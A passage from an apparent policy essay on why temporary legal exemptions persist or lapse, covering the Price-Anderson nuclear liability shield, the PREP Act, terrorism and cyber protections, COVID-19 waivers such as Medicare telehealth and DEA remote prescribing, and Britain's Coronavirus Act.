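The end of the Cold War does not explain the loss of the exemption well, because most of the changes came earlier. The Y-12 ruling came in 1984, while the Reagan administration was building up the nuclear arsenal and needed more from the plants. Congress created the safety board in 1988, and the FBI raided Rocky Flats five months before the Berlin Wall fell. Only the 1992 act came after the Soviet Union collapsed. The end of the Cold War probably did more to keep the exemption from coming back. Rocky Flats and Fernald both stopped production in 1989, and if the arms race had continued, a president would have had a strong reason to reopen them on easier terms.

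The damage had been accumulating since the 1950s, so it cannot explain the timing either. Y-12 stopped releasing mercury in 1977, and the lawsuit came six years later, after an employee had spoken out and the department had admitted the releases. At Fernald, residents sued when they learned about the leaks and the wells. Disclosure led people who had been harmed without knowing it to sue, and it gave state governments a reason to take their side. The states were much better organized than a plant's scattered neighbors, and they had a continuing interest in who controlled the permits.

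Courts made a difference because the hazardous waste law already applied to everyone else. The judge in the Y-12 case only had to decide that it applied to the Department of Energy too. Disclosure and lawsuits achieved much less where a statute protected the department, as it did with licensing.

The Groom Lake case helps to separate these causes. Workers there sued under the same hazardous waste law as the plaintiffs at Y-12, after the Cold War had ended, and the judge was sympathetic at first. But the government never disclosed what had been burned, and the workers lost. The cases differ in other ways too, since the government had more to hide at a base for testing secret aircraft than at a bomb plant whose location was public. Still, the comparison suggests that a court ruling against the government and the end of the Cold War are not enough to end an exemption if the government can withhold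 the evidence.

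## Liability shields that were meant to be temporary

When neighbors of the Fernald plant settled their lawsuit, the Department of Energy paid, not the company that had run the plant. The government had promised since the Manhattan Project to cover its nuclear contractors' liability. In 1957 Congress wrote that promise into the Price-Anderson Act, which also protected private companies that built power reactors. Congress gave the act a ten-year term, but after extensions it now expires on December 31, 2065.

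If a legislature gave the munitions plants a liability shield, the owners would still have to connect their interlocks, but they would lose less if they didn't. There can be better reasons to keep a shield than there were to keep the plants' exemption. Some companies might refuse to make a product without a shield, and some shields come with a guarantee that victims will be paid.

### A ten-year law for a new industry

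After 1954 private companies could own reactors, but few wanted to risk being sued over a catastrophe. Insurers offered $60 million of coverage, far more than they gave other industries, but did not think they were responsible for providing more. Consolidated Edison said in 1956 that it would build its reactor but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem, according to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a chapter of George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker's history of early nuclear regulation (1984).

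The Atomic Energy Commission asked for ten-year authority to cover all damage above the private insurance, because nobody could estimate how bad the worst accident would be. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had worked in insurance, expected Congress to reject an unlimited commitment. James Ramey, a committee aide, suggested a limit of $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Commissioner Willard Libby then testified that a total release from a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat would cause $50 million to $200 million of property damage, which made the limit look generous. A month later the commission sent Congress a new estimate of up to $900 million for a reactor the size of one already planned, but the committee kept its limit.

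Representative Chet Holifield dissented. He thought the insurers' refusal to provide full coverage was evidence of the danger, and he wanted the government to build reactors at isolated sites.

Price-Anderson is only partly an emergency measure. Congress declared no emergency, but the act's supporters feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Senator Albert Gore, arguing for a companion bill for the government to build reactors itself, spoke of "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 law journal note, describes the act as a "temporary, catalytic measure" due to expire in 1967.

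### One accident, from private insurance to Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* list the current amounts. Suppose an accident at one large reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public.

1. Private insurance for the site pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in a national pool split the remaining $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors in other states owes $1 billion for an accident it did nothing to cause.
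3. No reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year, so the pool takes a little over four years to pay in full.

If the damage is $40 billion instead, each reactor owes the maximum of $158 million plus a 5 percent surcharge, or $165.9 million. Together with the private insurance, these payments total about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing more, and Congress must decide whether to pay the other $23.7 billion. If Congress paid nothing, victims would receive an average of 41 cents for each dollar lost.

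Reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity are outside the pool. Their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million. That total has not changed since 1957, although inflation has removed nearly nine-tenths of its value. Some of the small reactors companies now hope to build would come under this older arrangement.

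The Department of Energy's contractors have a higher liability limit of $16.6 billion per accident, and the government covers all of it. In 1988 Congress considered excluding gross negligence and willful misconduct from this coverage, but instead made contractors subject to fines and criminal penalties for safety violations. Brown (2021) describes that debate in *Legislative History Of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act*, a study written for a group of contractors.

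### What changed at each renewal

| Year | New expiry date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1967 | Liability limited to $560 million, up to $500 million of it from the government |
| 1965 | 1977 | Government's share falls as private insurance grows |
| 1975 | 1987 | Owners of large reactors share the cost of any accident, up to $5 million per reactor |
| 1988 | 2002 | Limit per reactor rises to $63 million; coverage of weapons contractors becomes compulsory |
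| 2003 | End of 2003 | Short extension for power reactors only |
| 2005 | 2025 | Limit per reactor rises to $95.8 million, with adjustments for inflation |
| 2024 | 2065 | More coverage for the Department of Energy's contractors abroad |

Congress also made it easier for victims to sue. Since 1966, people harmed by a severe release have had to prove only their injury or loss, its amount, and that the radiation caused it, not that anyone was at fault. Congress extended the deadline for suing from ten years after the accident to twenty in 1975 and removed it in 1988, though victims must still sue within three years of discovering their injury and its cause. The 1988 change mattered because, according to medical experts cited in the 1990 note, about five-sixths of the cancers that radiation causes appear more than twenty years after exposure. Even so, a patient may find it almost impossible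 to prove that a particular cancer came from a particular reactor.

The government's share of the liability was phased out, but the limit on the companies' liability remained. In 1975 the government was still responsible for $435 million of the $560 million, according to a White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. By 1978 its share was $105 million, according to the Supreme Court's *Duke Power* ruling (published by Leagle), which upheld the limit on liability. In November 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the 80th large reactor. At $5 million per reactor, the payments came to $400 million, and private insurance supplied the other $160 million, so the government's share fell to zero. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the commission, describes this phase-out. It required no new vote because Congress had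 written the formula into the law seven years earlier.

The expiry dates had less effect. The authority to cover new reactors lapsed in 1987, 2002 and 2003, the last time for nineteen months. But a reactor keeps its coverage for as long as it operates, so a lapse threatened only reactors not yet under construction. Weapons contracts usually last no more than five years, so a long lapse in the Department of Energy's authority to cover its contractors would soon have left working contractors without coverage. Congress renewed that authority in December 2002, after a four-month lapse, and again in 2004.

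For the latest renewal of Price-Anderson, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the law as reactor technology changed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, asked for forty to fifty years or a permanent law in a 2023 article, *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*. In March 2024 Congress approved a forty-year extension, which E&E News reported was "tucked into" a government spending act, Public Law 118-47. Some accounts wrongly credit the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law passed later that year, probably because an earlier version of that bill would have extended Price-Anderson by twenty years.

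### Is the shield a subsidy?

The 1990 note argues that the limit hides the true cost of nuclear power, because companies don't pay for the damage from the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A similar American accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, since the pool would pay separately for each of the three reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the off-site cost of the worst accidents from reactor owners' license applications, and these ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion, depending on the plant.

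The size of the subsidy depends on the likelihood of accidents that cost more than the liability limit. Suppose the worst accident at a reactor would cost $50 billion, about $34 billion more than the limit. The owner avoids an average cost of about $340,000 a year if the chance of that accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, and about $3.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000. The average insurance premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, so the subsidy could be much smaller or much larger than what owners now pay for insurance. No American accident has cost more than the private insurance would cover. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, including advances for the living expenses of families who left their homes.

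Supporters reply that victims would do worse without the act. A company with $5 billion in assets that caused $40 billion of damage would go bankrupt after paying at most $5 billion, while the pool provides $16.3 billion. This is a good argument for the pool but a weaker one for the limit, because Congress could keep the pool and also make the responsible company pay until its assets ran out. Japanese law sets no limit on a reactor operator's liability, but after Fukushima the government still had to help with the compensation. Removing the limit would probably give owners more reason to be careful but not spare taxpayers the cost of a catastrophe.

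It is less clear whether companies would build reactors without the shield. After the September 11 attacks, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, quoted Vice President Dick Cheney as saying that nobody would invest in new reactors without it. The group asked why designs that the industry called inherently safe should need limited liability. A company might answer that even a very unlikely accident could destroy it, but then the public would be accepting a risk that the company's shareholders refuse to take.

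The 1990 note also claims that the shield harmed the industry by encouraging too much building, but its own figures suggest other causes. The cost of building a plant rose fifteenfold between about 1970 and 1986, while growth in electricity demand fell from 7 percent a year to little more than 2 percent in the mid-1970s. Utilities would probably have canceled many reactors even without Price-Anderson.

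### The PREP Act and COVID-19

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the secretary of health and human services create a liability shield without a vote in Congress. To do so, the secretary publishes a declaration that a disease is a public health emergency or that there is a credible risk it will become one. The declaration lists the protected products, such as vaccines, drugs and tests, and sets the dates of the protection. Manufacturers, distributors, officials who plan the programs and the people who give the vaccines are then immune from lawsuits over injuries from those products. The main exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and a victim who alleges it must sue in a single federal court in Washington.

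Injured people can instead apply to a federal compensation program within one year of receiving the product. The program can pay medical bills and part of their lost income, but nothing for pain or lawyers' fees. They cannot appeal a refusal to a court. By early 2025 people had filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products, and the program had paid fewer than a hundred. Most claims were still waiting for a decision, so these figures are better evidence of delay than of harsh decisions.

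People injured by routine childhood vaccines have better terms under a separate program that Congress created in 1986. They have three years to file, a judge can review their case, and the program pays their lawyers. Congress could have added COVID-19 vaccines to that program by taxing each dose, as it does for the vaccines already covered, but it had not done so by the end of 2024.

The first COVID-19 declaration came on March 10, 2020. On May 9, 2023, two days before the public health emergency ended, Secretary of Health and Human Services Xavier Becerra amended it to rest on the credible risk of a future emergency. In December 2024, his department's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended it to December 31, 2029. The extension was lawful because the act has always allowed a declaration to rest on a credible risk alone. A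 declaration can therefore outlast the emergency that prompted it, and the act sets no maximum length.

The amendment says that COVID-19 was still causing serious illness and that the country still needed to stockpile vaccines and treatments. It also cites access to vaccines at pharmacies, which has little to do with manufacturers' liability. The declaration lets pharmacists give COVID-19 and seasonal flu vaccines even where state law would stop them, and nearly 90 percent of Americans live within five miles of a pharmacy. As with Israel's state of emergency, other rules had come to depend on the measure, so ending it would have disrupted ordinary flu vaccinations.

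A later secretary can shorten the declaration, but the PREP Act does not let an amendment remove immunity for products people have already used. Someone injured by a vaccine in 2021 cannot sue its maker even if the declaration ends early.

### Terrorism insurance and cybersecurity

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the 2002 law that Gersen thought might have been unnecessary, protects insurers and does not stop victims from suing. As it did with Price-Anderson, Congress reduced the government's share over successive renewals.

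- Under the 2003 terms, the insurer paid the first 7 percent of its premiums, or $70 million, and the government paid 90 percent of the rest, or $567 million.
- Under the 2019 renewal, the insurer pays the first 20 percent, or $200 million, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest, or $400 million.

The 2019 renewal moved the expiry date to the end of 2027. The program had not paid any claims when it was renewed. The law lapsed for twelve days in January 2015, too short a time to show how insurers would manage without it.

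In 2015, Congress shielded companies from lawsuits for sharing technical details of cyberattacks with the government or one another. The protections had a ten-year term. They lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, after Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for them, objected to a simple renewal. Congress has since relied on temporary extensions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the latest extension lasts until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035.

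### Shields that ended

In 1976 American health officials feared a deadly swine flu epidemic, and insurers refused to cover the companies making the vaccine. Congress made the federal government the defendant in lawsuits over the vaccine, but only for doses given in that vaccination program. Officials halted the program that December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The epidemic never came, and the shield never covered another vaccine. When the insurance problem returned, Congress created similar but permanent protections through the childhood vaccine program in 1986 and the PREP Act in 2005.

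The Y2K Act of 1999 limited lawsuits over computers that could not handle dates in the year 2000. For example, it made customers wait up to 90 days for a company to fix the fault before suing. The danger had a clearer end than most, and Congress did not extend the act, which applied only to failures before January 1, 2003.

In April 2020 New York protected hospitals and nursing homes from most lawsuits over care during the pandemic, under a provision that a hospital trade association said it had drafted. In January 2021 the state attorney general reported that officials had greatly undercounted deaths among nursing home residents. The legislature repealed the shield in April 2021, while the pandemic was still going on. An appeals court later held that the repeal did not remove the protection for care given while the shield was in force.

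### Lobbying, usefulness and missing insurers

The lack of private insurance explains some of these shields. In 1957 insurers would sell $60 million of nuclear coverage, about $540 million in 2019 prices. They now sell $500 million, so their coverage has shrunk in real terms after more than sixty years of experience with reactors. Owners of large reactors must buy as much as insurers offer on reasonable terms, so the $500 million reflects what insurers are willing to sell. But the reactor owners' pool had replaced the government's money by 1982, so the shortage of insurance does not explain why the liability limit remained. It also does not fully explain the terrorism program, since some insurers had returned to that market before Congress acted.

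Lobbying better explains the length of the latest Price-Anderson extension. The report for the regulator recommended ten years, the industry wanted at least forty, and Congress chose forty. With ten-year terms, Congress would have had to reconsider the law in 2035, 2045 and 2055.

Governments also keep shields when they depend on the protected companies. Weapons contractors told Congress before the 1988 and 2005 renewals that they would stop working for the Department of Energy without a shield. Brown thinks the alternatives would be federal employees or less competent contractors with too little money to be worth suing, and the Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that no adequate alternative existed. The companies may have been bluffing, but the government could not have found out without risking its weapons program. It had no comparable need for swine flu vaccine after 1976 or for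 the computer industry's goodwill after 2000. New York did need its nursing homes, but they could hardly close when they lost their immunity. These few cases suggest that a shield is most likely to last when the protected company can credibly threaten to stop working. Similar threats could influence the debate over proposals to shield AI developers from lawsuits.

Expiry dates helped opponents of these shields less than Elbridge Gerry's argument of 1789 would suggest. Supporters often avoided a separate vote by attaching the shield to a bill that Congress could hardly refuse to pass, so legislators could vote against the shield only by voting against the whole bill. The PREP Act became law as part of a defense spending act. Congress extended coverage for weapons contractors in the defense bills of 2002 and 2004, and coverage for power reactors in the spending acts of 2003 and 2024. The cyber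 protections now depend on a stopgap spending law, and industry groups want their renewal in the next defense bill.

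## Which COVID-19 waivers lapsed and which became permanent

The COVID-19 waivers are easier to compare than the liability shields, which Congress created one at a time over more than half a century. Differences between the shields may reflect the decade in which each was created as much as the law itself. American officials granted hundreds of COVID-19 waivers within a few months, for the same reason, before anyone could know which would last. A list made in 2020 also includes waivers that people have since forgotten, which reduces the bias toward those that survived.

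The published counts differ because they cover different things. The White House budget office counted about 600 "temporary deregulatory or administrative actions" by federal agencies, according to Brookings' *Emergency rulemaking in response to COVID-19*. Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, found at least 846 federal and state rules that officials had suspended or waived, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pandemic silver lining*. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 382 changes of its own in *Regulatory Relief To Support Economic Recovery* (2020) and asked the public which to keep.

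Most of the health waivers concerned Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. By May 2021, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs both, had issued over 200 Medicare waivers and approved more than 600 Medicaid waivers or similar changes, according to Farb and Yocom's (2021) Senate testimony, *COVID-19 Program Flexibilities and Considerations for Their Continuation*. Every state waived some of the checks on people and firms that bill Medicaid, such as criminal background checks.

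Federal agencies outside health also relaxed rules because of the pandemic. GAO's *Agencies Increased Use of Some Regulatory Flexibilities* (2022) reports that 23 of 24 major federal agencies did so, and that 20 of them used waivers or exemptions more often than before.

### How officials relaxed the rules

Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the health secretary waive certain federal health care requirements, but only after the secretary declares a public health emergency and the president declares an emergency or disaster. A waiver ends when the underlying emergency ends, or after 60 days unless the secretary extends it. Some of these waivers applied automatically to every hospital or nursing home in the country. Providers could also request individual waivers, and CMS had processed more than 250,000 requests by March 2023, according to *The PHE is ending* (2023), a guide for health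 companies by the consulting firm EY.

Enforcement discretion is an agency's promise not to punish violations, like the EPA's in March 2020. HHS promised not to penalize doctors for treating patients in good faith over FaceTime or Skype, even if this violated medical privacy rules. That promise ended with the public health emergency in May 2023, and HHS then gave doctors 90 days to comply with the rules.

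An emergency use authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the sale of a test, drug or vaccine before full approval. It depends on a separate declaration, which lasts until the health secretary withdraws it. The end of the public health emergency therefore did not end the authorizations.

Congress had to act where a statute set the rule and gave officials no power to waive it. In March 2020, for example, it let the health secretary waive Medicare's legal limits on paying for telehealth (medical care by video or phone). Agencies could change their own regulations and policies without Congress, and could make those changes permanent. By December 2020, CMS had added some telehealth services to Medicare's permanent list.

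The legal default for most Medicare waivers was a return to the old rules. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reported that CMS had published lists of the waivers it had ended or made permanent, and had said that the others would end with the emergency unless the lists specified otherwise.

### Ten measures and their fates

| Rule relaxed | Fate by December 2026 | Who gained | Who bore the risk | Who had to act to end it |
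|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare pays for telehealth mainly for rural patients at approved clinics | Temporary until December 31, 2027; permanent for mental health care | Patients, doctors, telehealth companies | Taxpayers; patients whose illness a remote doctor misses | Nobody, if Congress lets it expire |
| A doctor must examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs online | Permanent replacement, with new conditions, from January 1, 2027 | Patients, doctors, telehealth companies | Patients given unsuitable drugs; people who misuse resold pills | Nobody, while it was temporary; now the drug agency |
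| Hospitals must have nurses on the premises around the clock (waived for hospital care at home) | Temporary until September 30, 2030 | Hospitals short of beds; patients who prefer home | Patients who get worse at home | Nobody, if Congress lets it expire |
| Nurse aides must complete their training within four months | Ended nationally in June 2022, with local exceptions into 2023 | Nursing homes | Residents | CMS, which ended it early |
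| Medicare pays for nursing home care only after three days in a hospital | Ended May 11, 2023 | Nursing homes and their patients | Taxpayers | Nobody, once the emergency ended |
| Firms must monitor and report pollution | Relaxed enforcement ended August 31, 2020 | Regulated firms | Neighbors | The EPA, which set an end date after criticism |
| Truck drivers may work only a limited number of hours | Ended October 2022 | Shippers, trucking companies | Drivers and other road users | Nobody, once the agency stopped renewing it |
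| Hand sanitizer makers must meet ordinary drug-making rules | Ended December 31, 2021 | Distilleries; buyers during the shortage | Users of badly made sanitizer | The FDA, which withdrew it early |
| Medical products need full approval before sale | No general end date; COVID-19 vaccine authorizations ended in August 2025 | Manufacturers, patients | Patients, if a product proved harmful or useless | The health secretary, or the FDA product by product |
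| Restaurants may not sell takeaway alcohol | Permanent in 29 states and Washington, D.C., by mid-2024 | Restaurants and customers | Drinkers and other road users | In permanent states, the legislature |

Of the ten measures, five have ended, two are still temporary, and one, the emergency authorizations, has partly ended. Permanent law has replaced the other two in much or all of the country. These are well-known measures, and telehealth is well known partly because it lasted, so the proportions are weak evidence about the hundreds of others.

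### Medicare telehealth, extension by extension

Before the pandemic, Medicare patients usually had to live in a rural area and travel to an approved clinic to receive telehealth. The share of eligible patients in traditional Medicare who used it rose from 6.9 percent in the first quarter of 2020 to 46.7 percent in the second, according to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026). It had fallen to 12.5 percent by the second quarter of 2025.

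In a spending act for 2021, Congress permanently allowed mental health patients to receive telehealth at home. For other care, it has moved the waiver's end date six times.

| Law signed | New end date |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 151 days after the emergency ends |
| December 2022 | December 31, 2024 |
| December 2024 | March 31, 2025 |
| March 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
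| February 2026 | December 31, 2027 |

Medicare's expanded telehealth coverage lapsed on October 1, 2025, when Congress failed to pass a spending law and much of the government shut down. In *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*, Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025) used electronic medical records to measure the effect. In the first 17 days of October, the share of visits by telehealth fell by 24 percent among patients in traditional Medicare compared with the previous three months. It fell by 13 percent among patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, even though those plans could still cover many telehealth services.

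Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the fall to doctors' uncertainty about whether Medicare would eventually pay. The smaller fall among Medicare Advantage patients, who kept most of their coverage during the lapse, supports this. Many doctors evidently expected Congress to restore the payments, and some of the visits were for mental health care, which Medicare still covered. Congress restored the payments on November 12 and backdated the coverage. Coverage lapsed again after January 30, 2026, during a four-day partial shutdown, and a law signed on February 3 covered the gap retroactively.

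Elbridge Gerry argued that expiry dates would let opponents of a law block its renewal, but telehealth lapsed because of a budget dispute, without anyone in Congress having to oppose telehealth itself. The latest extension separates the telehealth deadline from government funding deadlines, which makes another accidental lapse less likely, according to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA, 2026).

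Roll Call's *Doctors cancel telehealth appointments as Medicare coverage lapses* (2025) reports that telehealth has support in both parties and that lawmakers have kept it temporary mostly because of its cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that one five-month extension of some of the policies would cost $633 million. A budget watchdog group projected a cost of about $25 billion over ten years, EY reports. The official accounts for a short extension show only the cost of that extension, so Congress can renew the policy many times without voting on its full cost.

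CMS also allowed hospital care at home under a pandemic waiver, and Congress then extended the program alongside telehealth. The 2026 law extended it until September 30, 2030, nearly three years longer than it extended telehealth, according to Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*.

### Remote prescribing and the return of a weaker rule

In 2008 Congress required doctors to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled drugs over the internet. The rule was a response to the death of Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old who overdosed on Vicodin, an opioid painkiller bought from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him in person. The law allowed several exceptions, including one for doctors who obtained a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

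The DEA did not create that registration for eighteen years. In March 2020 it let doctors prescribe without the examination, and the DEA and a federal health agency later extended the permission through four temporary rules, according to the DEA (2026). The last was due to expire on January 1, 2027, after which even established patients would have needed an examination before their next prescription. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*, Backus (2026) reported that one Las Vegas psychiatrist described a rural patient who might have to drive six hours for the examination.

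The DEA announced a permanent system for telemedicine prescribing on December 2, 2026, a month before the deadline. Doctors must get a special registration, check state databases for a patient's other prescriptions, and keep extra records. Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists, may prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines, which include Adderall. The agency had proposed a nationwide database check but dropped it as unworkable, according to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026).

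The waiver for prescribing controlled substances by telehealth is hard to classify as lapsed or permanent. The temporary permission is ending and the 2008 law remains in force, but doctors will still be able to do most of what the waiver allowed. The telehealth lobby group ATA Action (2026) welcomed the DEA's final rule, while some lobbyists said parts of it could reduce access (Vaidya, 2026, *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*). Neither reaction shows whether the new safeguards will prevent overdoses. Pharmacies do not have to start reporting prescriptions under the new system until 2028, and prescribers have until 2032.

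### Did the waivers end because the emergency did?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks the legal method used to grant a waiver usually decided whether it lasted. Officials could grant a waiver quickly by tying it to an emergency declaration, but the old rule then returned automatically when the declaration ended. The three-day hospital rule fits this account well. Takeaway alcohol also fits, because many states suspended their bans through laws with their own expiry dates, which gave restaurants time to campaign.

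The account is less convincing for the other four measures that ended. The EPA, the FDA, CMS and the trucking regulator withdrew or stopped renewing exemptions before the federal emergency ended in May 2023. Officials judged that the need had passed, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, or that the harm had become too great. The FDA, for instance, no longer needed distilleries to make sanitizer once the usual manufacturers could meet demand. An expiry date still helped in the trucking case, because the regulator only had to stop renewing its order.

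Waivers tied to the emergency declaration did not always end with it. Medicare's telehealth waivers depended on the same declaration as the waiver of the three-day rule, but Congress first extended them fourteen months before the declaration ended. Waivers tied to the declaration would expire automatically unless their supporters won a majority in Congress, as telehealth's supporters did.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants waived rules to stay waived by default. Under its proposal, a federal agency would have to give public notice and invite comments before reinstating a rule, and Congress could block the rule's return. Granting the waiver would not require the same process. The proposal would suit a rule that was never useful, but under it a labor ministry could waive the interlock rule in a day and need many months to restore it, while the factory owners lobbied against each step.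 By Gersen's reasoning about who has to act, exemptions would then last much longer, even if nobody could show that they were safe.

### Organized beneficiaries

Telehealth companies, doctors' associations and hospitals all campaigned for the extensions, and ASHA credited the 2026 law to its own "sustained advocacy". Restaurants campaigned to keep takeaway alcohol. Organized opposition affected the outcome in Pennsylvania, where alcohol distributors, who disliked the new competition, joined with law-and-order legislators in 2021 to end takeaway sales of cocktails and other drinks. In 2024 restaurants and manufacturers won a new law allowing these sales again.

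Nursing homes were also organized, but both of their measures in the table lapsed. Their trade association supported a bill to give temporary aides two more years to qualify, which Congress did not pass. Trucking companies and their customers also had plenty of influence, but the limits on drivers' hours still came back.

Which waivers lasted may depend more on who bore the risk than on the strength of the lobby. A patient who sees a doctor by video accepts a small risk and benefits from staying at home, so patients and companies asked Congress for the same thing. A nursing home resident gains little from an untrained aide, unless the alternative is no aide at all. Someone driving near an exhausted trucker gains even less. Of the five measures that ended, four put most of the risk on people other than the main beneficiaries. The exception is the waiver of the three-day rule, which mainly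 cost taxpayers money. Takeaway alcohol doesn't fit the pattern either, because it lasted even though drunk drivers endanger others.

Ten cases are too few to establish this pattern, though it is encouraging for anyone who expects scattered victims always to lose to organized groups. In most of the cases, the legal default favored the victims. The chemical company's neighbors would not have had that advantage if a legislature had repealed the protective rule.

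### Evidence that the relaxed rule worked

Agencies could have used the pandemic to learn which waivers worked, then kept those and ended the rest. HHS took a step toward this in 2020 when it asked the public for evidence about its 382 changes. But by late 2021, only 15 of the 24 agencies GAO surveyed had finished assessing even one of their relaxed rules, and only 10 had used an assessment to make a decision. Some officials told GAO that they had not assessed a measure because it was supposed to be temporary, which leaves an agency without evidence when someone proposes making the measure permanent.

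The methadone take-home waiver is the best example of one that lasted because of evidence. Patients taking methadone for opioid addiction normally had to collect most doses in person at a clinic. In March 2020 HHS allowed stable patients to take home up to 28 days' supply, and in 2024 it made the change permanent. Researchers had found that methadone's share of overdose deaths fell between 2019 and 2021. Rapidly rising deaths from illegal fentanyl would have reduced that share anyway, but the finding gave officials some reason to think that patients were not dying from the extra doses.

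Evidence also helped to end the waiver for nurse aides. In April 2022 CMS said that inspectors had found serious problems in nursing homes, including weight loss, depression and pressure sores among residents, and gave the homes 60 days' notice that the waiver would end. Nursing homes had also lost staff and shut out visitors during the pandemic, so the inspections could not show that untrained aides had caused the problems, though CMS had reason to suspect it.

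The evidence on telehealth is mixed and inconclusive. KFF cites research that found modest increases in the number of visits and in spending per person where telehealth use was higher. It also cites an investigation, which found that only 0.2 percent of providers who billed for telehealth in the first year of the pandemic had billing patterns that posed a high risk to Medicare. That finding counters the fear of widespread fraud but provides little evidence on whether doctors miss more illnesses in remote visits.

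A 2024 study that Congress ordered found that patients who received hospital care at home generally had lower death rates than similar patients in hospitals. Hospitals choose which patients to treat at home, however, and those patients may have been healthier to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. Congress extended the program with that uncertainty unresolved. For takeaway alcohol, the Competitive Enterprise Institute emphasizes public satisfaction, which gives legislatures a reason to act but does not show how the change affected drunk driving.

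### What share lasted

Pluribus News reported that most health policy waivers had ended but gave no percentage, and nobody seems to have measured what share of all pandemic waivers is still in force. The best evidence on an entire category of waivers concerns medical licensing. Early in the pandemic, almost every state let doctors from other states treat its residents remotely, and most of those waivers expired, according to *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*. In their place, 40 states now belong to a compact that speeds up licensing, but a doctor who wanted a license in every state would still pay about $90,000, the Competitive Enterprise Institute reports.

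A researcher could make a proper count by starting with the HHS list of 382 changes and looking up what happened to each, including obscure ones such as later deadlines for research grant applications. The resulting percentage could be misleading, because a waiver for late grant applications would count the same as one for untrained nurse aides. The count would also need a category for rules like the DEA's, which replaced both the old practice and the waiver.

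Even an accurate percentage would mean little without the same figure for temporary exemptions granted in ordinary years. The licensing waivers do make it hard to defend the version of the ratchet theory in which nearly every emergency exemption becomes permanent, because most states went back to requiring a local license.

### Britain's Coronavirus Act

The United Kingdom put many of its emergency powers into a single law, the Coronavirus Act 2020, which took effect on March 25, 2020. Most of its temporary provisions were to expire after two years. The House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them and approved them each time. The government had a large majority, so opponents had little chance of ending any of them.

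The act relaxed some legal safeguards as well as imposing controls. One provision would have let the authorities detain a mentally ill person on one doctor's recommendation instead of the two the law normally required. Ministers never brought it into force in England, and removed it in December 2020. Another let English councils suspend some of their duties to assess and care for disabled and older people. Eight councils used it in the spring of 2020, and ministers ended the power in July 2021.

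Most of the act's remaining provisions expired in March 2022. Ministers extended a few for up to six months, including those on video hearings in court, and Parliament then passed a permanent law on video hearings. The March expiry was a weak test of whether an expiry date can end emergency powers, because England had lifted its last domestic restrictions a month earlier and few people still wanted the powers. Ministers had ordered England's lockdowns under a separate public health law from 1984, which has no expiry date and is still in force.

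One of the most disputed British exemptions was made outside the Coronavirus Act. In March 2020 the health secretary allowed women in England to take both pills for an early abortion at home after a remote consultation, without first visiting a clinic. The government planned to end this in August 2022. Doctors' organizations and abortion providers campaigned to keep it, while opponents argued that a remote doctor could not reliably judge how far a pregnancy had advanced or whether someone was coercing the patient. In March 2022 the Commons voted 215 to 188 to make it permanent.

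## Emergency controls and suspensions that were ended

The last powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed when hardly anyone still wanted them. Governments have also ended emergency measures that had determined defenders, and the best-known examples come from the two world wars. Most of these were controls that burdened firms or voters. In each war, Britain also promised to restore workplace rules that trade unions had given up to help production. It largely kept its 1915 promise but never carried out the one it made in 1942.

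### American railroads and price ceilings

President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, when war freight had congested the eastern lines. The government paid the owners rent, and the Federal Control Act of 1918 let it keep the railroads for up to 21 months after a peace treaty took effect. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and a separate peace with Germany came only in November 1921, so the government could have held the railroads until August 1923. Wilson returned them to their owners on March 1, 1920, less than sixteen months after the armistice.

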